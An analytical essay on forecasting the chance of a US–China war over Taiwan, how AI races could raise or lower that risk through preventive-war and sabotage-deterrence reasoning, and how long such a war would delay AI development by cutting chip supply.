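The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known work on how well experts forecast political events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 specialists over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence funded between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some amateurs were consistently much more accurate than other participants, especially when they worked in teams and updated their forecasts often. Most of the tournament's questions resolved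 within about a year, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast a war in 2029.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Predicting a Taiwan war looks more like predicting border changes, because the war may depend on one leader's decision, while a nuclear programme takes years to build and leaves evidence along the way.

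The Taiwan question has produced only a little evidence. Metaculus resolved the part about an invasion before 2025 as "no", and the community scored 90.6 out of a possible 100, which corresponds to an average forecast of about 6 percent under the site's scoring formula. A constant forecast of 1 percent would have scored higher, but one peaceful outcome isn't enough to show which forecast was better.

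AI systems now make such forecasts too. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested several language models on the first week of the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the outcome. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published before each one, from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. They asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check, and had the models end each answer with a probability.

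Just before the first strikes, the models generally judged the American build-up to be more than a routine threat. They disagreed about whether Washington might still prefer sanctions or diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, although both had just written that strikes looked imminent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged that the size of the deployment had made diplomacy unlikely. Once the fighting started, the models first predicted quick containment, then shifted toward predicting a longer war as news came in. Li and colleagues found them more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political questions involving many actors.

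We can't tell from these results how far to trust a model's probability for Taiwan. Li and colleagues treat the exercise as a study of reasoning, not a forecasting benchmark, and some of the events they asked about had only a week to happen. They also studied a crisis that became a war. A model that predicted fighting after every military build-up would have looked accurate in February 2026, so a proper test would also need crises that ended peacefully.

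### Turning prices into yearly rates

A market gives the chance of an invasion by some date, while a timeline model needs a hazard rate, the chance in each year if no invasion has come before. Two prices with different deadlines are enough to calculate one. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes older Manifold prices of 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The difference, 15 points, is the chance that an invasion comes in 2028 or 2029. It can only come then if it hasn't come already, so the forecaster divides by the 78 percent chance of reaching 2028 without one:

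(0.37 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.19

The chance of an invasion in 2028–29, if none comes first, is therefore 19 percent. To spread this over two years at an equal rate, take the square root of the chance of peace:

1 − √(1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.10

The 19 percent chance over two years works out to 10 percent a year. Halving the 19 percent gives nearly the same answer here, but halving becomes less accurate as probabilities rise. The post's writer thought the 22 percent was a bit high and had bet accordingly. Lowering the first figure while keeping the second would move more of the risk into 2028–29.

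The later prices require more care because the forecaster has to combine Polymarket's 13 percent by the end of 2027 with Manifold's 32 percent before 2030, and these come from different months and from markets with different traders and rules. Combining them anyway gives (0.32 − 0.13) / 0.87, or 22 percent for 2028–29, which is about 12 percent a year.

| Source of the prices | Period | Chance of invasion if none comes first | Per year |
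|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2026–27 | 16% | 8% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2028–29 | 13% | 6% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2030–34 | 16% | 3% |
| Manifold, older prices | 2028–29 | 19% | 10% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | May 2026 to end of 2029 | 32% | 10% |
| Polymarket, July 2026 | July 2026 to end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Polymarket and Manifold combined | 2028–29 | 22% | 12% |

The Metaculus rates come from an older copy of the question, which showed a 5 percent chance of an invasion before 2026, 20 percent before 2028, 30 percent before 2030 and 41 percent before 2035. The rates fall over time, implying that the danger is greatest now and will fade. US officials expect nearly the opposite, with little risk before 2028 and more afterwards. A forecaster who agrees with the officials shouldn't use one constant rate for the whole period.

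Forecasters also have to decide whether the officials think the risk of war has been delayed or reduced. Suppose forecasters take "increasingly unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance before 2028. If they keep Manifold's 32 percent for the whole period to 2030, the rate for 2028–29 rises to about 15 percent a year. If they instead keep the later rate at 10 percent a year, the total falls to 23 percent. The rate may also change after Taiwan's election, depending on who wins. If the ruling party has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the risk of war is 12 percent a year if it wins and 4 percent if it loses, the average is about 9 percent a year. Once the votes are in, forecasters should replace that average with the rate that matches the result.

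Forecasts with a fixed end date also go out of date when nothing happens. The July 2025 Metaculus figures put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 30 percent, and about 11 percentage points of that fell in the months up to October 2026. Those months passed without an invasion, so the same forecast now implies about 21 percent, not 30, for the time remaining.

For 2028–29, the rates in the table range from 6 to 12 percent a year, while the historical record of Taiwan alone suggests about 1 percent. China's preparations seem to justify a figure well above 1 percent, but the markets' biases and the long history of premature warnings are reasons to go below the top of the table's range. A forecaster might reasonably start at 5 percent a year and test the effects of 2 and 10 percent.

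All the market figures cover invasions for any reason, including AI. If a forecaster thinks that a fifth of a 5 percent annual risk comes from AI progress or beliefs about it, the annual risk of wars that do not depend on AI is 4 percent. Adding a separate estimate for AI-driven wars to the full 5 percent would count the AI-related risk twice.

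## Estimating how AI changes the chance of war

Nobody has fought a war because of AI, so forecasters can't get the chance of an AI-driven war from a base rate. They must start with an argument for why AI would cause one and judge how likely each step is. The best-known argument is that a state about to fall far behind in AI would attack while it still could. Others concern Taiwan's chip factories, military uses of AI that make a crisis harder to control, and smaller wars that draw in the great powers.

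### The preventive-war argument

The theory behind this argument comes from "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 20 points of damage to each. War is then worth 30 points to each on average, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each side more than 30. Fearon concluded that rational states fail to reach such bargains mainly for two reasons. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve because each has a motive to bluff, or they may see a good bargain but not trust each other to keep it.

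Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explains how a large, fast shift in power produces that distrust. Suppose one state knows its chance of winning a war will soon fall from 50 to 5 percent. Its rival would promise an even division in return for peace now, but both sides know the rival can demand nearly everything once it is stronger. The weakening state may then fight even though neither side has misjudged the other. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which builds on Powell's result, peace survives such a shift only if war would damage the weakening state enough.

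AI can cause a war in this way only if it shifts power sharply, rival governments see the shift coming, the leading state cannot convincingly promise restraint, and an attack has a good chance of stopping that state's AI project.

### When an attack would pay

A simple calculation shows how confident a government would have to be before it attacked. As before, it has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now and a 5 percent chance after its rival gains decisive AI, and war reduces its payoff by 20 points. The calculation assumes that in peacetime the government's share of what is in dispute equals its chance of winning, and that a war would end the rival's AI project whoever won.

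Attacking now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points. If the government waits and the rival's project fails, it keeps its 50 points. If the project succeeds, it has only 5, a loss of 45. Writing q for the chance that the rival succeeds, the government gains by attacking only if

0.50 − 0.20 > 0.50 − 0.45q, or q > 0.20 / 0.45 ≈ 0.44

It therefore has to believe that the rival has more than a 44 percent chance of success. This threshold is the loss from attacking divided by the loss that the attack would prevent.

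Doubt makes q smaller. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A government that was 75 percent sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all three were true at 42 percent. That is just too low for it to attack, even if its leaders take AI very seriously.

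Secrecy can make an attack more or less likely. If the rival hides its data centres or keeps copies of its models elsewhere, an attack may not end the project. If the chance of ending it is 60 percent, an attack prevents on average only 27 of the 45 points of loss, and the threshold rises to 74 percent. But a government that can't see into its rival's laboratories may raise its estimate of q, because it can't rule out a breakthrough.

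If leaders value the loss of several cities at 200 points, a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation adds 20 points to the expected loss from war and raises the threshold for attacking to 89 percent. Above a 12.5 percent chance, attacking is worse than not attacking, even if the rival is certain to succeed. But if leaders think that decisive AI would let the rival destroy their state, and they also value that loss at 200 points, the threshold falls to 20 percent, even with a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation.

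### Testing the premises

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power so sharply between nuclear states. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

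To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden stockpile, and the defender could add decoys. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. To get past a missile shield, the defender could use weapons that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country as traffickers smuggle drugs.

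One obvious objection is that Fearon reasons from what we can imagine now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if we allow AI any power consistent with physics, we can imagine endless threats and no defence against them, which makes useful discussion of policy impossible. That is a fair point about method, but it doesn't make such powers less likely. His argument is more persuasive for AI that is only somewhat better than people. Suppose a nuclear arsenal meant that a rival's AI cut a state's chance of winning only from 50 to 35 percent. That 15-point loss would be less than the damage from the war, so attacking would never be worthwhile.

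However, Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that leaders could attack because they fear a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon thinks a premeditated attempt at a disarming strike is unlikely. He worries more that in an intense crisis, each side will fear that the other will strike first.

Rivals might not see a shift coming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which lowers the risk of preventive war. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often misleading. A government might therefore notice a rival's lead too late to attack, or attack because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead.

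Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and a state may feel it must strike first. A forecaster who agrees with Kreps should raise the chance of war for every extra year before AGI, while one who agrees with Brundage should assign more of the risk to futures where AI advances quickly.

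Patell and Guest find two difficulties with a leading state's promise of restraint. The penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also be replaced by more aggressive ones, or become more aggressive themselves as dominance comes within reach. In their mathematical model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than the loss from fighting a war divided by the loss from being dominated. This condition has the same form as the 44 percent threshold, but it concerns doubt about the leading state's intentions instead of the technology.

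Their model also shows why a state can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, so it would spend the same amount. A promise is more convincing if the state would lose something by breaking it. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

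Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today. But a rival that already has doubts may need only a little reassurance to stay below the threshold, and only until it catches up.

An attack might not be feasible either. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might not stop an AI project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating pace.

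*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework for judging these pressures. Its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If that is right, forecasters should worry about the United States attacking a Chinese project that is about to catch up at least as much as they worry about the scenario most often discussed, in which China attacks an American project that is pulling ahead. A United States that already had AGI would know what it can do, and might have better means of attack.

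A forecaster can multiply these judgements to get a rough probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some country's AI project looks close to decisive by the end of 2032, a 30 percent chance that a rival then thinks it would gain from attacking, and a 15 percent chance that the rival goes to war instead of choosing sabotage, negotiation or a faster project of its own. The result is about 2 percent over six years, or 0.4 percent a year. The inputs are illustrative, but they show that war can be unlikely even if the preventive-war argument is sound.

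### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could secretly interfere with the rival's AI training and, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

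*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should strengthen the arrangement. Forecasters need only the prediction. IAPS also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

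A country has less to lose from sabotage than from war, so sabotage becomes attractive sooner. In the earlier example, if the country loses 5 points by sabotaging the project and has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, sabotage is worthwhile once the rival's chance of success exceeds 22 percent, half the threshold for war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither country would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious stage at which to attack.

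Defenders of MAIM can reply that a saboteur needs only to delay a project, which might require damaging a few of the largest sites, and that openness and clear warnings would help each side judge when the other had gone too far. This reply would be weaker if companies could train the best models across hundreds of smaller data centres instead of the few enormous ones they now need. But openness also gives a rival a better list of targets.

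Mueller raises a further problem with covert sabotage. If the victim can't tell who did it, the attacker may expect to escape punishment, and the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

Resilience is another way to reduce the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If such measures kept a state's chance of winning at 20 percent instead of 5 percent after its rival gained advanced AI, its loss would be 30 points and its threshold for war would rise from 44 to 67 percent.

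An AI forecast should estimate the probability of sabotage separately from that of war, because sabotage could delay AI without starting a war. It can then estimate how often sabotage would escalate. If serious sabotage had a 10 percent chance of happening each year and a 5 percent chance of leading to war, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of war. If deterrence worked perfectly, superintelligence would arrive later even though neither war nor sabotage had occurred.

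### Taiwan's chips

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls are weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Many analysts used to believe that the industry protected the island because a war would cut off chips that China needed too and give the United States a strong economic reason to intervene. But export controls reduce China's access to Taiwan's best AI chips, so China has less to lose if the factories close. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, taking Taiwan could achieve unification and also remove much of that lead.

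The incentive would be strongest in the next few years. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, which turns them into finished components. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, a war would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause that damage would have a reason to act early.

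The older view is still partly right. Chinese manufacturers buy large quantities of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and a war would also hurt the rest of China's economy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves consider politics the main influence on Beijing's decision. They list reasons for Xi Jinping to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the readiness of his forces, and they suggest that Beijing may regard talk of AGI as hype. China also has safer ways to pressure the United States, such as restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

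The factories give Beijing more to gain from an attack and also more to lose, so both effects can operate at once. The public evidence supports only a modest increase in the chance of war, because US officials attribute Beijing's timing to military readiness and elections. Someone who puts the risk of an invasion for other reasons at 4 percent a year might add 1 percentage point for AI. They should add more if Chinese leaders begin to describe the American lead in AI as a threat to the country's survival, and less if Washington lets China buy more advanced chips. Moving production to Arizona has an uncertain effect, because it reduces both Beijing's reason to attack Taiwan and Washington's reason to defend it.

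### Military uses of AI

AI can also make war more likely even when nobody in government is thinking about superintelligence. An attacker might use AI to break into an enemy's command systems unnoticed. Rendall and colleagues point out that the enemy could then enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was, and both sides might expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit if both sides are equally exposed, because commanders who can't be sure their own systems will work have a reason not to start a complicated operation. He worries more that one side could disable the other's communications while protecting its own.

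Fearon guesses that AI-guided weapons would mostly help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground or water where sensors can find them. That would make an invasion of Taiwan harder. But better targeting could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang add in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that an autonomous weapon in a smaller war could misidentify a great power's forces and attack them.

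AI that made submarines or mobile launchers easier to find would threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States can respond with decoys and new delivery systems. Russia, for example, developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because of American missile defences. These responses take years to develop, and a crisis would be most dangerous before they were ready.

Shorter decision times might matter most. According to Kempkey and colleagues, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before ruling it out. Faster weapons would leave less time for this, so a government might delegate part of the launch decision to AI. Several countries have given assurances that they won't delegate nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power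 would keep to this, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation. AI might assess a warning without the fear that could affect an official's judgment, but an enemy could deceive it.

| Variable | Evidence of a higher risk | Evidence of a lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | One country repeatedly breaks into another's military command systems | Both countries find intrusions quickly |
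| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that select their own targets operate near great-power forces | Drones and mines keep defeating invasions |
| Threats to nuclear forces | Navies get better at tracking submarines | States add decoys and disperse their weapons |
| Decision times | Militaries plan to respond before people can check a warning | Governments require human approval and test their crisis hotlines |

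These variables can enter a forecast as a multiplier. If AI raises the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 5 to 6 percent, the multiplier is 1.2. Forecasters shouldn't multiply together a separate estimate for each row, because the effects overlap. A cyberattack on an early-warning system, for example, also threatens nuclear forces and shortens decision times. Four multipliers of 1.2 would roughly double the risk, which is probably too much.

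### How AI could lower the risk

The multiplier could also be below 1. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help governments monitor arms control agreements, judge each other more accurately and make binding commitments. These would address misjudgement and the inability to trust a bargain, the two causes of war that Fearon identified in 1995. Rapid economic growth might also leave states with less to fight over.

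Verification is difficult because a data centre that trains a civilian model can look exactly like one that trains a military model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, think that controlling AI itself would require showing inspectors too many military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards that would make military systems recognisable, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments paid more for approved systems or excluded unapproved ones from their markets.

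Such measures will reduce the risk only if they work before the most dangerous period. Patell and Guest still list verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem. A forecaster might therefore keep the multiplier above 1 for the next few years and lower it later if governments begin to use verification.

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Most research on AI and conflict concerns great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues study smaller wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups. They ask whether these are much less important than great-power war as a source of catastrophe, or might come within a factor of ten of it. They examine whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from losing control of advanced AI.

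For the hypothesis about great-power war they offer two models. One follows a single conflict as it escalates:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that governments de-escalate)

They call the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but because the rate of smaller wars is one of the factors, it is better read as the expected number of great-power wars a year. They don't assign values to the factors. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars in a year, close to the 61 recorded in 2024, the most since 1946. If great powers back opposing sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those begin to escalate, and governments stop the escalation 95 percent of the time, the expected number is 0.015, or about a 1.5 percent chance of a great-power war each year. If governments succeed only 90 percent of the time, the expected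 number doubles.

The Cold War is an awkward case for this model, because dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and could keep some distance from the forces they supported. The fear is that AI will weaken these protections. Crisis management is a plausible explanation, but proxy wars may also have been less dangerous than they seemed. We can't tell how dangerous they were just from the fact that none led to a superpower war. If there were 40 such wars and each had a 7 percent chance of causing one, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none did.

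The other model covers indirect effects:

instability effect × normal rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

The instability effect is the number by which smaller wars multiply the risk of a great-power war, so 1.0 means they make no difference. If there is normally a serious crisis every two years and 2 percent of crises become wars, the risk is 1 percent a year, and an instability effect of 1.3 would raise it to 1.3 percent. Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to raise the multiplier by damaging trust and changing alliances. Smaller wars also let countries test weapons. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have shared military lessons and technology from the war in Ukraine, which could speed up an arms race. Forecasters who start from a historical base rate should include in the multiplier only what has changed since the period the rate covers, because the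 rate already includes great-power wars that began as smaller ones.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support dismissing smaller wars as a cause of great-power war or catastrophic terrorism. On terrorism, they cite the spread of drone skills to Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although so far human skill has spread, not AI. People fighting a war might also rush to deploy unreliable AI systems, give them too much power and lose control of them, but Kempkey and colleagues consider this hypothesis too speculative for a formula.

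Kempkey and colleagues judge the direction of these effects but not their size. When they call an increase "likely", they mean that some increase is likely, and they say that the effect on great-power war may be small. They also assume that capable AI will spread to smaller states and armed groups, and they don't estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't show that smaller wars come within a factor of ten of it. Forecasters have to supply the sizes. If the normal risk is 1 percent a year, an instability effect of 1.05 would add 0.05 percentage points and an effect of 2 would add a full point. Both are consistent with the paper's conclusions.

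## Estimating what a war would do to AI development

A war over Taiwan would slow AI mainly by stopping the supply of new chips, because most of AI companies' existing chips are in other countries and would keep running. To estimate the delay, forecasters have to work out which parts of the supply chain would stop, how quickly factories elsewhere could replace them, and how much researchers could do with less compute than planned. The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence. Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf and chipmakers ran short of helium, but nobody attacked chip factories.

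### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip crosses several borders before anyone uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs it, and a fab (a chip factory) prints the design onto silicon wafers. The best fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, and a data centre supplies them with power and cooling.

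The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips. That figure dates from before TSMC made advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably a little lower now. Chipmakers rarely publish the output of individual fabs, so forecasters have to estimate how much the rest of the world could make.

The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2023) that TSMC's Arizona site would have only a single-digit percentage of the company's capacity. TSMC has since raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. TechPowerUp reports that this will pay for three more fabs and two advanced packaging plants, but these take years to build. In South Korea, Samsung can make advanced processors, though it has struggled to match TSMC's yield, the share of chips that work. Japan supplies essential chemicals and wafers but makes few leading-edge processors.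 China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's best machines, and according to Lawfare, the country's rapid expansion of chip production has had mixed success.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post, simulates American and Chinese compute after an invasion. It assumes that the two countries' domestic fabs make 10 percent or less of what the world market used to supply. This guess seems a reasonable starting point.

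AI companies could get less than a tenth of their pre-war chip supply, because the production stage with the least capacity limits output. If fabs outside Taiwan could make 15 percent of the pre-war number of AI chips, but packaging plants outside Taiwan could finish only 8 percent, AI companies would get 8 percent. They could also get more than a tenth by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. If AI chips made up a third of the world's advanced chip production before the war and all of the remaining tenth afterwards, their supply would fall to 30 percent of its pre-war level.

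How long the shortage lasts depends on what happens to the fabs. They would probably survive a blockade, but they might have to shut down until ships got through, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and many of its materials. In an invasion, either side might bomb them, or the Taiwanese might disable them first. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would demolish its fabs, since this would wreck its own economy and remove one reason for the United States to help. They find sabotage more credible. Engineers could make the fabs unusable to China, without orders from the government, by contaminating the optics of a lithography machine or tampering with the plates that carry a chip's pattern.

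Chips already in American data centres would be safe unless the war spread to the United States. But AI companies have little compute to spare. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, quotes Alphabet and Meta executives saying in late 2025 that demand exceeded what they could build. In a shortage, companies would have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

### How far behind AI would fall

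The compute that AI companies have installed is a stock, and each year's new chips add to it. Suppose it starts at 1 and would grow 2.5-fold a year in peacetime, reaching 2.5 after one year and 6.25 after two. The planned addition for the first year is therefore 1.5. If a war cuts additions to a tenth of that amount, or 0.15 a year, the stock after two years is

1 + (2 × 0.15) = 1.30

In peacetime the companies would have reached 1.30 in about three and a half months. Dividing the logarithm of the shortfall by the logarithm of the yearly growth gives the lag in years:

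ln(6.25 / 1.30) / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.7

The replacement rate makes less difference than one might expect:

| Yearly additions, as a share of the first year's plan | Stock after two years | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.7 |
| 10%, and the war destroys a fifth of existing compute | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.5 |

Even if fabs elsewhere supplied as many new chips each year as were planned for the first year, AI companies would fall half a year behind, because the planned number was meant to grow. The lag can't exceed the length of the interruption unless existing chips fail or the war destroys them.

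The lag stays at 1.7 years only if growth returns to 2.5-fold a year as soon as the two years are over. Manufacturers would then have to deliver 1.95 units of new compute in the third year, 13 times the wartime rate. A slower recovery seems much more likely. If they deliver 1.5 units a year in the third and fourth years, the stock reaches 4.30 by the end of the fourth year and the lag grows to 2.4 years. A forecaster who assumes that growth returns to normal as soon as the war ends will underestimate the delay.

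Researchers would also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. The forum post quotes the assumption in *AI 2027* that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If algorithms also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) would grow 6.25-fold a year in peacetime and reach about 39 times its starting level after two years. With the war, compute would reach 1.30 times its starting level and efficiency 6.25 times, so effective compute would reach about 8.1 times its starting level, only 10 months behind the peacetime path.

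The 10-month figure is probably too low, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the shortage means they take two years to make one normal year of algorithmic progress, effective compute reaches only 3.25 and the delay is 16 months. The extent to which algorithmic progress depends on experiments therefore matters about as much to the forecast as the number of fabs that survive. AI systems that do research make algorithmic progress depend even more on compute, since they run on the same chips.

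### Published estimates of the delay

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates. The first, from a report, is that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The second, from a 2022 discussion, is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Other estimates fall between these or are higher. According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher at the bureau that runs the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs, suggested that a single missile could stop iPhone production for about three years.

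| Estimate | What the world loses | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | TSMC | Time for rivals to catch up |
| About 3 years | The Hsinchu fabs, after one missile | Time without new iPhones |
| Perhaps 15 years | All of Taiwan's chip industry | Time at early-2000s production levels |
| 15–20 years | Much of the industry in Taiwan and South Korea | How far back electronics would go |

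The last estimate comes from an analyst's scenario that Tom's Hardware also reported. It describes how old the technology would be, which is different from how long recovery would take, because engineers who already know how to make a modern chip wouldn't have to spend 15 years reinventing it.

Most of the gap between 20 months and 15 years comes from assumptions about suppliers and engineers. Samsung could match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still lack the factories to serve TSMC's customers. It would first have to free capacity from existing contracts, and Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's process, make new plates and wait for yields to improve. New fabs would come later. Participants in the 2022 discussion also assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's specialised suppliers, on which Samsung and Intel depend too, and the engineers who know how to run the most difficult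 processes. They thought replacing all this would cost trillions of dollars and that rebuilding the expertise would take longer than rebuilding the factories.

The 15-year estimate seems too pessimistic for AI. It covers all chips, and AI companies could probably buy a growing share of those still available. Governments would also treat the shortage as an emergency. The stock calculation shouldn't combine 15 years with the peacetime growth rate, because growing 2.5-fold a year for that long would multiply compute about 930,000 times, and some of that growth would not have happened even without a war.

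New fabs have also weakened the case for a very long delay. A commenter on the forum post thinks the Arizona fab is ahead of schedule and expects a smaller slowdown than people did in 2022. In the stock calculation, if fabs outside Taiwan could supply 30 percent of planned additions instead of 10, the lag after two years would fall from 1.7 years to 1.3, a gain of about five months. But Arizona can't provide that gain if it lacks packaging plants to finish its chips or depends on engineers and parts from Taiwan for repairs.

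The economic damage could slow the recovery further. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. Having less money to spend on chips would make little difference while chips are scarce, but it would matter more when companies needed investors to pay for new fabs.

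For a war that destroys TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, a delay of one to two and a half years seems a reasonable central range. The upper end allows for a slow recovery, and the lower end for continuing algorithmic progress. For a blockade that leaves the fabs intact, a forecaster can start with its length and add a few months for restarting production. Three months without deliveries would hardly affect the date of AGI if companies could make up the shipments afterwards.

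### Whether the United States or China would gain

A war could slow AI everywhere and still change which country leads. The forum post on Taiwan war timelines leaves the question open but gives several reasons why the United States might keep its advantage. The United States has a larger stock of chips and would still have Intel and the chip plants in Arizona, while China would lose the Taiwanese chips it also relies on. Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and would try harder to prevent smuggling.

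The case for China starts with American companies losing more than nine-tenths of their supply of new chips. China's fabs are less advanced, but the United States would find it hard to stop them without bombing the mainland. Yadav and Reason add that a government could subsidise training on older chips, which they think would cost less than 10 to 20 times as much as training on the newest ones. A state at war might accept that expense, though it would be enormous for a company.

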